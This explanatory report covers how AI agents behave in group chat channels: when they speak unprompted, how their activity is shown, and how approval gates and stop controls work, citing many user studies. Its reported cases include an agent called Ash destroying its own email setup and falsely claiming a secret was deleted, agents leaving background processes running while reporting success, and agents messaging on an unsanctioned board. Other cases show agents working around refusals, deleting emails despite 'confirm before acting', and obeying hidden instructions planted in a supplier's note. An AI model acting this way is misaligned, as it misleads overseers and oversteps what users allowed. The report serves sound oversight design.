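Suppose *B* is 10 and *c* is 1, so that a useful answer does ten times as much good as a useless message does harm to one reader. The threshold for speaking is then a probability of about 0.09 with one reader, 0.5 with ten and 0.8 with forty. An agent that is right 60% of the time would be well worth having in a private chat, barely worth it in a channel of ten, and a nuisance in a channel of forty.

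These numbers are invented, and the formula sets the threshold too low because it ignores the interruptions that useful messages cause. An answer that helps one person still interrupts everyone else. If each of the other readers loses *c* even when the answer is useful, the threshold becomes *nc* / (*B* + *c*). It is 0.91 for ten readers, and with eleven or more the agent can never be sure enough to justify a public message for one person's benefit.

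When everyone needs the news, the threshold for posting doesn't depend on the size of the channel. If an outage warning is worth 10 to every reader, the threshold is 0.09 whether there are five readers or five hundred. An agent could therefore reasonably announce an outage to the whole channel more readily than it would post advice that only one member needs.

An agent could send its advice privately, so that only one person reads it. Colleagues then cannot correct it, as happened when an agent answered a sensitive question in private. A private message can also disturb other people indirectly. *Exploring Needs and Design Opportunities for Proactive Information Support* (Zhou, Rivera Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) studied ten people talking face to face in three groups. One person in each group wore a headset that displayed suggestions written by a researcher behind the scenes. Participants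 welcomed the suggestions when the conversation stalled or drifted, but found them disruptive during casual talk. One person without a headset felt that the wearer kept making irrelevant remarks, and some wearers felt pressure to respond to the suggestions.

Any such rule also needs a reliable estimate of *p*. Koala's score was the model's rating of its own draft, and Houde and colleagues found these ratings poor enough to need outside rules. A developer could check the scores by recording how often people found messages with a given score, such as 75, useful. Newer models may rate their drafts better than Koala's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models did, but that would also have to be measured in real channels.

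The agents in *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* (2025) form thoughts in the background and choose when to voice them. People preferred the resulting conversations 82% of the time, but they were rating simulated conversations between AI participants, so the agents hadn't interrupted the raters themselves.

### Asking before contributing

If an agent can't tell whether its help is welcome, it can ask. *Observe, Ask, Intervene* (Houtti, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examines this approach in spoken video meetings. In nine initial sessions, participants designed a "virtual co-host" to make meetings more inclusive, and they wanted it to check with people before acting on their behalf. The researchers turned this into a procedure in which the software observes the meeting, asks people about it, and intervenes only if their answers indicate a problem.

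They then tested a simple version with 68 people in 12 groups of four to seven. Each group met on Discord and ranked 15 items by their importance for survival at sea. Seven of the groups (40 people) had the co-host. The meetings were spoken, but the co-host sent private text messages, following fixed rules based on how long each person had talked.

Between the eighth and fifteenth minutes, the co-host wrote to everyone who had spoken less than average. It asked whether they had felt able to express themselves, whether other members had inhibited them, and whether they had any anonymous advice for the host. If an answer suggested a problem, the co-host privately messaged the host, and in some cases the person who had talked most, with a chart of speaking times.

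The co-host questioned 17 people, of whom four found it distracting and ten did not. In interviews, all but one of the quiet participants preferred a co-host that asked first to one that acted on its own. They worried that it might misread them, but even when the researchers told them to assume it could read them perfectly, they still wanted to be asked. Participants' patience was limited, though. Fourteen answered at least one question, eleven answered the first two, and seven answered all three, but only one of those seven offered any advice.

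The interventions had little effect. In the first five groups with the co-host, people's answers triggered only two interventions, one because of a typing error. The researchers therefore triggered more by hand in two more groups. Two of the three biggest talkers missed every message. Hosts mostly looked at their messages and then explained the criticism away. One host, who did 69% of the talking, finished the meeting in about 13 minutes, compared with a median of 28. When asked about a quiet member, this host replied that the person would have spoken up if they'd had something to say.

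Even so, people in groups with the co-host rated their meetings higher for communication and for freedom from status effects. Ratings for discussion quality and teamwork did not differ significantly. The pattern was much the same in groups where the co-host never intervened, and Houtti and colleagues suspect that its presence alone led people to give more generous ratings. This is also a reason to be careful with Koala's 4.46, since people can like a feature that changes very little.

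When an agent asks in a text channel whether it should speak, everyone reads the question and then, if someone says yes, the answer. "Shall I explain why the build failed?" is longer than an answer that just names the expired certificate. Asking in public saves attention only when the answer is long or likely to be unwanted. Asking privately saves more, provided the agent can tell who would benefit. Two of Koala's users suggested that it should ask first, but Houde and colleagues didn't build that setting.

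Participants in Houtti and colleagues' study also wanted criticism to stay private, because a public chart of speaking times would embarrass people. But in earlier research that the study cites, a chart visible to the whole group had led the biggest talkers to speak less, so privacy may have removed the pressure that made people change. Designers of text agents face a similar choice about how to address people who contribute little. In *How Should the Agent Communicate to the Group?*, Do, Kong and colleagues built five communication strategies for an agent that encourages such people in group chats.

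### Why people are slow to silence an agent

A control helps only if people use it, and in a group they may be reluctant to. Johnson, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, studied this in speech. Eighteen pairs of friends, colleagues or partners held three discussions by video with an agent called Lisa, and the researchers varied how prominent it was:

- In "roundtable" mode, Lisa appeared at the table with the two people. It could speak after three seconds of silence, and they had no button to remove it.
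- In "peripheral" mode, Lisa was smaller and off to one side. It could raise a virtual hand but could speak only once someone had clicked to invite it in. Either person could send it out again at any time.
- In "breakout" mode, Lisa was absent from the discussion, and each person could visit a private room to consult it.

Each discussion lasted about 12 to 15 minutes. The researchers also gave Lisa a position to argue for, without telling the participants, to see how people handled its influence.

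Participants most often ranked peripheral mode first overall, and some liked being able to remove the agent, Lisa, even though they rarely did. Many invited it in earlier than they had planned because they were curious about its raised hand. Most pairs then kept it in for the rest of the discussion, even when they were visibly frustrated. One person said that sending it out "didn't really feel worth it".

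Removing Lisa also meant dealing with the other person. One participant asked, "Why'd you kick her out?", and people often gave in to avoid an argument.

Several participants said they treated Lisa like a colleague. They held back from interrupting it and disagreed with it more gently than they would have in private. One said, "You're afraid of the judgment of other humans", and another said the AI doesn't care. They were polite largely because another person was watching. Someone alone with a chatbot can close the window, but in a group, silencing the agent can look rude and may cut off something a colleague wanted to hear.

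Consulting Lisa in private removed this pressure, and people left the room when they disagreed with Lisa. But it also weakened oversight. The researchers had told one person in each pair to hold a strong view, and these people reported watching for Lisa's errors less in breakout mode than in peripheral mode. Some participants also brought back only the points that supported their own side. When Lisa was in the shared discussion, one sceptical person could get the other to question it too.

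Johnson and colleagues varied Lisa's prominence and people's control over it together, so the study can't separate the two effects. It also involved only pairs and dealt with speech, where a talking agent keeps everyone else from being heard. Changing a setting in a text channel may feel less rude, and in a channel of forty people, whoever changes it may not know who will mind. There are hints of the same politeness in text. One Koala user asked it to "leave the rest to us, ok?" and later thanked it for its ideas before saying the group would get in touch if needed.

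An agent's tone may also affect how people respond to it. One participant would probably have interrupted Lisa more if it had been less kind. One of Koala's users found its enthusiastic praise off-putting and would have preferred a neutral bot. A plainer style might make it easier for people to silence an agent, though neither study tested this.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that software could automatically reduce an agent's prominence when people stop engaging with it. For example, an agent whose last three unprompted messages in a channel got no reply or reaction could go back to speaking only when someone mentions it, without anyone having to be rude. This would sometimes silence a useful agent, because people often benefit from a message without responding to it.

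### When members want different settings

When some members want an agent to speak up and others want it quiet, one preference has to take priority. The studies report opinions about whose should, but they don't compare different rules for deciding. In the second Koala study, everyone had access to the panel, but a member of only one of the six groups changed a setting on their own initiative. That person later worried that the change had been intrusive for a colleague, who hadn't minded. The participants already knew each other and worked in groups of two or three, so serious conflict was unlikely.

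One participant compared the settings for larger groups to an office thermostat that only a few people may adjust. Another was happy for anyone to change them in a small informal group but wanted an administrator to control them in a bigger channel. Leaving the settings to an administrator is simple and ensures that everyone sees the same conversation. But an administrator who seldom reads the channel won't experience the interruptions, and an owner who is proud of the agent may underestimate them.

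Another participant proposed putting the change to a majority vote. A colleague objected that many people in large groups don't read every message, so a small minority could decide the outcome. Votes also don't measure how much each person gains or loses. Suppose six members each gain 1 from an agent that speaks unprompted, and four others, whose work needs concentration, each lose 3. The change passes six to four, but the group is worse off by 6.

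Personal hiding would let each member collapse or mute the agent's unprompted messages. Members could do this privately and without negotiation, which avoids the social difficulty that Johnson and colleagues describe. It also makes interruptions less disruptive overall. If thirty people in a channel of forty hide these messages, the threshold in the earlier illustration falls from 0.8 to 0.5.

When members can hide an agent's messages, they no longer all see the same conversation. Someone who has hidden the agent may see colleagues replying to a message they can't see, and fewer people are watching for the agent's mistakes. Collapsing each message to a single line that people can open would reduce both problems. Hiding the agent also doesn't stop it from reading what that person writes, which may be what they objected to.

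These options can be combined. There is a good case for letting any member switch the shared setting to mention-only for a few hours, but requiring an administrator's decision or a vote to make the agent more talkative. Anyone who wants help from a mention-only agent can still ask for it, whereas people who want quiet can't avoid an agent that speaks unprompted unless the platform lets them hide it. The main loss from mention-only would be warnings that nobody knew to ask for, so the agent should still be allowed to post about outages and other urgent news that concerns everyone.

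How well this would work over months is unknown. *Group Conversational Agents*, a review of 53 studies, found that researchers mostly design such agents as short-term interventions for a single problem. Members of a long-running channel might get tired of an agent they liked on the first day, or learn to scroll past everything it posts, including the occasional message they needed.

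## Showing what an agent is doing while it works

An agent may take a few seconds or several hours to handle a request, and its final message can look much the same whether it did the work well, badly or not at all. The activity view shows what the agent is doing while it works. Members need this view to see whether the agent is still working and to catch mistakes while they can still correct them.

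### From a status line to a list of sessions

Slack introduced many of its current displays for agents during 2026. The simplest is a working indicator, which shows only that the agent has received a request. Slack recommends showing one immediately, which can be an emoji reaction. A status line adds a few words, such as "Searching your workspace...", and changes as the work progresses. Since March, apps in channels have been able to show status lines without adopting Slack's separate side panel for assistants, according to Slack's *Set status method scope update* (2026).

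A list of steps gives more detail. In February, Slack's *Apps can now display thinking steps to users!* (2026) announced two ways to build one, a task card that displays a single step and a plan block that groups several. Each step is pending, in progress, complete or in error. By default, Slack places the cards between pieces of the agent's text and leaves out steps that haven't started. The "plan" setting shows the steps together. If one step is "Delete the old branch", a colleague using the default display first learns of the deletion as it begins, whereas a plan gives them some time to object.

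Within these steps, the agent can name the tools it uses. Slack advises developers to write "Looking up your calendar" instead of the technical name of the call. It says they should show actions that create, send or delete something, and can group or play down those that only read. This keeps the list short, but reading can also do harm. A member may mind the agent opening their performance review much more than they mind it creating a ticket.

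Streaming displays the answer line by line as the model writes it, so readers can redirect the agent before it finishes. A stream can stay open for only 10 minutes, even if the agent is still adding text. For longer work, Slack recommends posting a message at the start and updating it with a plan as the steps progress.

The newest kind of display collects an agent's tasks in one place. Slack's *The next wave of Agent messaging experience* (2026) introduced agent sessions in August, each with a title, a status and a stop button. People see the sessions they subscribe to in a list, so they don't have to open a separate thread for each agent. The status names take some learning. An agent is "processing" while it works, "suspended" when it needs a person's input, and "active" when it has finished and is ready for another prompt.

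### One request in a channel of twelve

Suppose Priya asks an agent in an engineering channel to find out why last night's build failed and to open a ticket for the repair. Tom opens the thread to follow the work. Ines reads only the main channel. If the developer has followed Slack's guidance, they might see this:

| Stage | Priya, who asked | Tom, who opened the thread | Ines, in the main channel |
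| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request | Her message, a status line and a new session in her list | The message and the status line | The message, perhaps with an emoji reaction |
| Plan | "Reading the build log", "Checking for an existing ticket", "Creating a ticket" | The same plan | Nothing |
| Access problem | A private message with a button to connect her account to the ticket system | A plan that has stopped moving | Nothing |
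| Answer | Text that appears as the model writes it | The same text | Nothing |
| Recap | The cause, a link to the ticket and any step the agent skipped | The same recap | Nothing, unless the agent also posts a notice in the channel |

The agent would also ask for confirmation before it created the ticket.

The access problem is the most awkward stage to show in a shared thread. In Slack's guide, GitHub's app handles one with an ephemeral message, which only one user can see. Doing the same here would keep the details of Priya's account out of the thread, but Tom couldn't tell whether the agent was waiting for her or had crashed, so he might ask again or start on the repair himself. A public line reading "Waiting for Priya" would avoid this and reveal almost nothing.

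Slack wants the recap to include links to whatever the agent created or changed, and reasons for anything it left out. In this case, the agent might report that a certificate expired at midnight, and that it couldn't assign the ticket to Ravi because he isn't a project member. The steps then collapse so the answer comes first. If the agent had repaired the build in a code channel, Tom could also open the changed lines in a side panel and judge the repair itself.

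People in the thread don't see the model's full instructions, the whole build log or the exact commands that the tools ran unless the developer chooses to post them. This is partly for readability and partly for privacy. Even a short step such as "Reading #redundancy-planning" would reveal to everyone in the thread that the channel exists, even if the agent's answer never mentioned it. Developers who keep private material out of an agent's public replies would need to keep it out of step and source names too.

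### What people miss when they check an agent's steps

A detailed view of an agent's work is useful only if it helps people notice mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that tested whether it does, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an experimental interface for an agent that operates a web browser. The interface lists the agent's plan and every action, with summaries and screenshots.

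In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time with the agent. Among completed attempts, the result was wrong in one of nine at ordering a pizza, five of ten at collecting tuna recipes, and ten of twelve at working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed they lived outside Washington State, one after the interface prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

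Participants complained that the step list was long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three kinds of summary. A flowchart showed the agent's actions in order. A "citation" version explained the answer in text, with links to evidence. A "specification" listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made. When participants judged finished tasks, they recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification.

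The tasks differed between designs, and people spent longest on the specification, so these percentages don't establish which design is best. Participants' explanations are more informative, as those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. A flowchart shows the outline of a process much better than how well each step was carried out, so people can miss a badly executed step in a sensible outline.

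The third study compared the original step list with a new interface that linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant screenshot and text. Twelve new participants judged four answers with each interface. They were right 35 times out of 48 with the old one and 37 times with the new one, a difference too small to mean much. When they correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 271 seconds with the old interface and 230 with the new one. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new interface, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. With so few participants, the size of both effects is very uncertain.

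A plausible cause of the rise in misplaced confidence is that the researchers marked requirements as met whenever the agent reported in its own steps that they were, even if this was false. An error could therefore appear beside a green tick.

*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result for a different task. Its interface splits a run into an activity feed, a timeline, a technical log and a record of commands. Eight people used both this interface and an existing dashboard to answer questions about recordings of an agent training an image classifier and improving a prompt for medical questions. They took 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard. Their accuracy was 93% with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard, though a single score of 50% on the dashboard accounts for part of that gap.

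The questions covered topics such as how long the agent had spent on each activity and which files it had produced, and participants received guidance on where to find the information. The study therefore shows that a good layout helps people look up a fact once they know what they want. Visitors to the aquarium's website had a harder task because nobody told them to ask about the youth price.

Outside experiments, people may rarely watch agents work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly used software agents. The developers rarely monitored an agent in real time, and most never set out to read its reasoning. They noticed trouble from rough signs, such as a task running unusually long. One developer found that correcting an agent partway through didn't work, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the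 prompt and start again.

The users put far more effort into planning the work and reviewing the result than into watching the agent work. Several also assumed the agent had followed its plan, which is risky because an agent can depart from its plan. One said, "I just look at the plan" and "I don't care what it does in between."

The developers mostly gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, so there was often little to watch. The interviews also date from July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 people interviewed worked for the same company. Someone whose agent now works for hours might check on it more often. Even so, an activity view will probably be more useful if it helps someone who glances at it occasionally, or comes back an hour later, find the one step that needs attention. It would be unwise to design it for someone who reads every step.

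### The agent's account and the system's record

An agent's step list can also be wrong. In the pizza task, the agent's log listed three items as added to the cart. The participant believed it, but the cart in the browser contained only two of them.

Shapira and colleagues describe a more serious example in their first case. A researcher who didn't own the agent, Ash, gave it a made-up password to keep secret. Ash wrote that it would "reply silently via email only" but posted the reply in a public Discord channel, which revealed that the secret existed. The researcher then asked Ash to delete the email containing the password.

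Ash had no tool for deleting emails. When the researcher kept pressing, it suggested resetting the whole email account, and checked with her again before going ahead. It then reported, "Email account RESET completed", and claimed that the secret was gone. But it had deleted only the email setup on its own machine, and the owner found the message still in the mailbox on the provider's website. Ash had lost its access to email, and the owner had to reinstall the mail software by hand.

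The next day, the owner asked Ash to post a summary of the previous day. Ash's long post on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, included the line "Nuclear options work". Anyone who relied on that post would have drawn the wrong conclusion from the episode.

A better activity view might have exposed the public reply, because Discord recorded exactly where Ash posted it. The failed deletion would have been harder to catch, because a log of Ash's commands would have correctly shown that the local reset succeeded. A person or an automated check had to look in the mailbox to discover that the secret was still there.

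There are three kinds of evidence about an agent's work: what the agent reports, what the software recorded it doing, and what state it left things in. Slack's displays mostly contain the agent's reports and the software's records, and a reader can't easily tell them apart. The developer's app controls what it sends to these displays, although Slack promotes them as a way to see an agent's "reasoning unfold in real time". Slack's *agents.sessions.setStatus method* also lets the app declare its own status. A card can therefore show "complete" because a tool returned a result, or because the model wrote that it had finished.

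Some status lines aren't meant to report anything. With an older method, Slack accepts up to ten loading messages from an app and rotates through them, so a new message doesn't necessarily mean that the work is progressing. One example in Slack's *Governance and trust* is "spinning the digital hamster wheel...". The same guide also calls for the agent's state to be "visible and queryable, not just described or narrated", and suggests commands that show members the agent's recent activity, or its current goal, constraints and decisions. These commands would be an improvement if they retrieve stored data, but if they ask the model to describe its state, members would still be relying on narration.

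Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents*, argue that the environment in which an agent runs should automatically record changes of state, the work done and every exchange with a person. In their example, the system logs the moment an agent generates a draft of a group email, and a model uses that entry to determine that it is time to ask a person for approval. The paper proposes a design and doesn't test whether people oversee such an agent better. Having the environment keep the record still seems right, because an agent that is mistaken about its work will usually repeat the mistake in its own report.

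A platform such as Slack should therefore generate the items for which it already holds the evidence:

- Who made the request. At present, the app can name this person when it creates a session, and Slack requires them to be a member of the channel. Where a message started the work, the platform could take the name from the message instead.
- When the work started and when the agent last did anything on the platform. An agent that has crashed can't update its own status, but Slack could still display "No activity for 14 minutes".
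- Where each message went and who can read it. Beside Ash's supposedly silent reply, such a line would have shown that it was public.
- What the agent changed on the platform itself, such as the messages it edited and the files it uploaded.

Slack can't monitor what an agent does on its owner's servers or in a separate ticket system. The program that connects the agent to its tools should record each tool call as it starts and finishes, without relying on the model to describe it. It should also confirm important results with the service concerned, for example by looking up a new ticket in the ticket system. Members still have to trust the owner to run this program honestly and competently.

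Only the model can supply its reasons and some of its assumptions. These are worth showing, since participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study praised the list of assumptions, and two used it to find errors. But the interface should present the reasons and assumptions as the agent's account, and shouldn't put a green tick beside a claim that no other software has checked.

Another model can do some of the checking. AgentGUI includes an automated manager that breaks a task into criteria and looks in the agent's messages and files for evidence that each was met. Zhao and colleagues tested it on agents producing 15 files from a synthetic patient's records. With one small model, average completion rose from 44% to 78% after a single audit and another attempt. The score measured only whether the files existed, so files full of errors could still have counted. Such a check could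 catch an unfinished job before anyone in the channel spent time on it.

### How much detail a channel can use

In all three studies, each participant dealt with agents alone. In a channel, the time needed to read a longer step list adds up across readers. If a list takes a minute to read, twelve people spend twelve minutes in total, usually to find nothing wrong. But if the agent hides the list, a colleague who would have recognised a mistake may never see it.

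Slack's compromise is to show each step as a short phrase and let people open the details. This works well in a channel if the visible part includes what people most need to know. "Couldn't find the youth price, so estimated it" is only slightly longer than "Compared ticket prices", but it gives anyone who knows the price a reason to step in. The collapsed view should therefore show failed steps, estimates and changes to other systems, even if it hides a long series of successful searches.

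Colleagues may be worse than the requester at judging the result. Three participants in the aquarium task noticed that prices varied by day. One wanted to use the average price, another the highest, and the third the weekend price. Tom can't know which price Priya wants unless she has said so. But he may know something about the build that she doesn't. The studies don't measure this benefit, because nobody in them had a colleague looking at the same screen.

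The studies also provide no direct evidence on whether people in a channel rely on each other to watch the agent. In the earlier experiment with pairs and the video agent Lisa, a sceptical partner could get the other person to question the agent, so having someone else present may sometimes help.

If Priya would catch a particular error 60% of the time working alone, ten people checking independently would do equally well if each had only about a 9% chance of catching it. A shared view could therefore be safer even if everyone became much less careful. But people in a channel don't check independently. They read the same plausible plan and may all accept it for the same reason, or all skip the same tedious task.

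Researchers could test this directly by planting the same error in channels of different sizes and recording whether and how quickly anyone reported it. Participants would need to have other work to do during the test. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study, people had about five minutes per answer and nothing else to do, so they could give each answer more attention than a colleague's request normally gets.

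For now, it is safest to assume that a task needs a named person to check it. The activity view could show that Priya is responsible and let her hand the job to Tom when she leaves. This takes only one line on the screen. It could also lead everyone else to watch even less closely, so it works only if Priya checks the task.

### Work that the channel doesn't show

Even a complete and accurate view of a thread shows only part of what an agent does, because some of its work may continue after the recap. In the Agents of Chaos study, agents responded to brief requests by starting background processes with no condition for stopping, then reported success. Members would see a finished task in the thread while the process kept running on the agent's machine. A recap should therefore use the machine's own list of processes and schedules to show what the agent has left running, including heartbeats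 and other timed jobs, and when each will end.

Private messages create another gap. Priya could tell the agent in a direct message to skip the slow tests, and Tom would see only that the build had passed. Copying her message into the thread would violate her privacy and might discourage people from asking the agent sensitive questions. The thread could instead include a note that the agent had received an instruction elsewhere. Tom would then know to ask, though the note would still reveal that someone had been talking to the agent.

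Agents can also communicate with each other by routes the channel doesn't display. After someone manipulated Ash's instructions, it sent another agent, Flux, an email intended to make Flux shut down. A person following only the Discord channel would have had no reason to suspect this unless one of the agents mentioned it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI evaluation had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board.

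Slack and Discord can't detect an agent's exchanges on other services. The agent's owner is more likely to detect them, because its emails and network connections pass through systems the owner can monitor and log. The activity view could at least show other members which outside services the agent can use to send messages, so they don't assume it is idle when the thread is quiet.

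## Approving, pausing and stopping an agent

An activity view helps people notice that an agent is about to make a mistake, but only if someone looks at the right moment. An approval gate makes the agent wait until a person consents. Once an agent is doing something wrong, people need stop controls, which range from cancelling one task to withdrawing the agent's access to other services.

### Which actions need approval

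Slack advises developers to require confirmation before an agent creates, sends or deletes content. It also warns that asking about every action trains people to click without reading. Following both pieces of advice is hard, because an agent that repairs a build constantly creates and deletes files.

A more useful test is how hard the action would be to undo. In the failed-build example, the agent can read the log and edit its own copy of the code without asking. It needs approval to delete the only copy of a branch or email customers about the fault, because nobody can undo either action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, suggests that prompts should show whether people could recover from the action, and recommends stronger warnings where they couldn't. In a channel, there is also a case for approval when an action reaches people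 who didn't ask for it, since deleting a notification sent to forty members doesn't undo the interruption.

The program that connects the agent to its tools has to enforce the approval gate, because a model might not follow an instruction to ask first. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway.

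A refusal must also cover other ways of taking the same action. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several of an agent's requests, but the agent continued with another approach. If Priya refuses to let an agent delete a branch, the gate should block the deletion whichever command the agent tries next.

### What the preview must show

Many approval prompts show a command without explaining what it would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files, and 31 of them involved such prompts. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code is in that script.

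Even an exact description of the action can mislead. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the filename is ordinary, so the request looks fine unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

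The researchers tested four prompts on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each design. Everyone judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
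| The same facts, organised around a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last design had a sentence above the buttons stating that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows, with links to the supporting events. The reviewer then decided whether doing so broke the restriction.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. It is uncertain whether the last design was better than the log. People using it approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests after adjustment, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either design. So there is a good case for showing the restriction and the history, but a weaker one for any particular layout.

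In a channel, a restriction on the agent may come from someone other than the person who made the request. Suppose Priya asks the agent to email customers about the build, and Tom wrote earlier in the thread that the cause was still confidential. A good preview would include the full email and a note such as "This email goes to 214 customers and names the expired certificate as the cause. Tom wrote at 10:40 that the cause was still confidential. Nobody can unsend the email." If the preview contains private material, only Priya should see it.

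The reviewer may not answer for hours, and the agent's plans or the list of recipients could change in the meantime. Hossain and colleagues therefore tie the approval to the exact action the reviewer saw, and their design checks again if the details change. The design takes those details from a record of the agent's tool calls, so an agent can't get approval by misdescribing its action.

### "Allow once" and "always allow"

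Slack's example for developers has three buttons: "Always allow", "Allow once" and "Deny". Slack recommends that an agent ask about every new capability at first, then stop asking about the kinds of action a user always allows. This leaves users more attention for less familiar requests, provided they choose "Always allow" because they trust the agent with that action.

People often give an agent standing permission to make the prompts go away. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that such choices silently widen what the agent may do. The permission also stays in effect long after the prompt is gone.

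An "always allow" option is particularly ambiguous in a group. If Priya always allows an agent to create tickets, the permission could cover only her own requests, everyone's requests in that channel, or every request in the workspace. The button label should specify which, and the narrowest meaning is the safest default. The channel could also list these standing permissions so that an administrator can withdraw Priya's when she changes jobs.

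People may accept narrower permissions if the interface makes them easy to choose. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system called Conleash, which reuses an approval only within stated limits, such as which tool the agent may use and on what. Participants granted these limited permissions 46.3% of the time, 3.5 times as often as with ordinary prompts.

Asking people to set rules in advance worked less well in Yan's experiment. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. The second group decided only on the ten actions that a model had flagged, including all seven unrequested ones. The third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four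 categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and using private information.

People in the third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. They approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group that judged everything. The reason is unclear, but they may have felt that their rules had already dealt with the risk. The comparison is also imperfect, because Yan added some people to this group after random assignment had ended, and they saw prompts only in the categories they had set to "ask". Their "never" rules blocked all 31 of the unrequested actions they covered, so a few firm prohibitions may do more good than a long list of "ask" rules.

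### How often people catch a bad request

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses "approval fatigue" to mean that people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of it. The company had 1,053 paid testers work with its coding agent, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

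Auto mode, in which a separate model checks each action, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed, so having them review everything auto mode let through would have raised the total only to 943.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and they might have been more careful if their own files had been at risk. The company also reports that its users approve 97% of permission prompts, but this is weak evidence of carelessness because most prompts are for safe commands. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them. People may engage more with a decision about the whole approach than with a single command, although plans may also be wrong more often. Approving a plan is a reasonable substitute for approving each step if software checks that the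 agent keeps to the plan.

People also miss mistakes in finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with some knowledge of Python a coding agent and six tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. Participants fixed it in 28 of 71 cases. After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking an approver "Are you sure?" therefore probably wouldn't help.

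Participants were more careful after a visible failure, but perhaps not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, and some tasks were harder than others. People who caught the hidden defects spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, while those who missed them spent 5.8. An approver who responds to a complicated change within a few seconds probably hasn't checked it.

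Human oversight helps in some situations. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied websites with manipulative designs, such as a pre-ticked box agreeing to share personal data. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and oversaw OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, on eight others. They watched recordings of the agent and could let it continue or reject its actions.

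Averaged over the 16 designs, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time alone and 85% when overseeing the agent. The gain was largest for preselected settings, where avoidance rose from 33% to 80%. Avoidance fell from 40% to 25% on pages that made registration look compulsory. According to the paper's text, oversight helped with 14 of the 16 designs, but in its table avoidance rose for ten, stayed at 100% for four, and fell for two. Only about 11 people faced each design in each condition, so one person could change a result by around nine percentage points.

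In a study by Tang and colleagues, participants working with an agent often avoided manipulative designs without noticing them, because they rejected the task when the agent did something unexpected. They reported noticing such designs less often than when they worked alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had chosen and not at the rest of the page, which the study calls attentional tunnelling. An approval prompt could have the same effect if it presents one proposed action and no alternatives.

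Together, these experiments support using automatic checks for routine actions, and human approval for a few decisions where the approver has information the software lacks.

### Who may approve in a group

All of these experiments tested people individually, so they don't establish who should approve an action in a channel.

The person who made the request, in this case Priya, is usually the easiest to reach and knows what they wanted. But Priya can't consent for everyone the action affects, and she may not have the authority to take that action herself. The agent's owner can change its permissions, but may be asleep or know nothing about the build. A sensible rule is that only someone who could take the action without the agent should approve it. Under that rule, Priya could approve a ticket, but only a release manager could approve a release. The software should check the approver's account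 ID, not the display name.

Letting any member approve a request is quick, but it makes wrong approvals more likely if others can still approve after someone refuses. Suppose that each of ten members would wrongly approve a bad request 40% of the time, roughly the rate in Yan's first group, and that they decide independently. If the first answer is final, the request has a 40% chance of going through. If the buttons stay active for everyone else after a refusal, the chance that at least one of the ten approves is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or over 99%. One refusal should therefore close the request until someone changes it.

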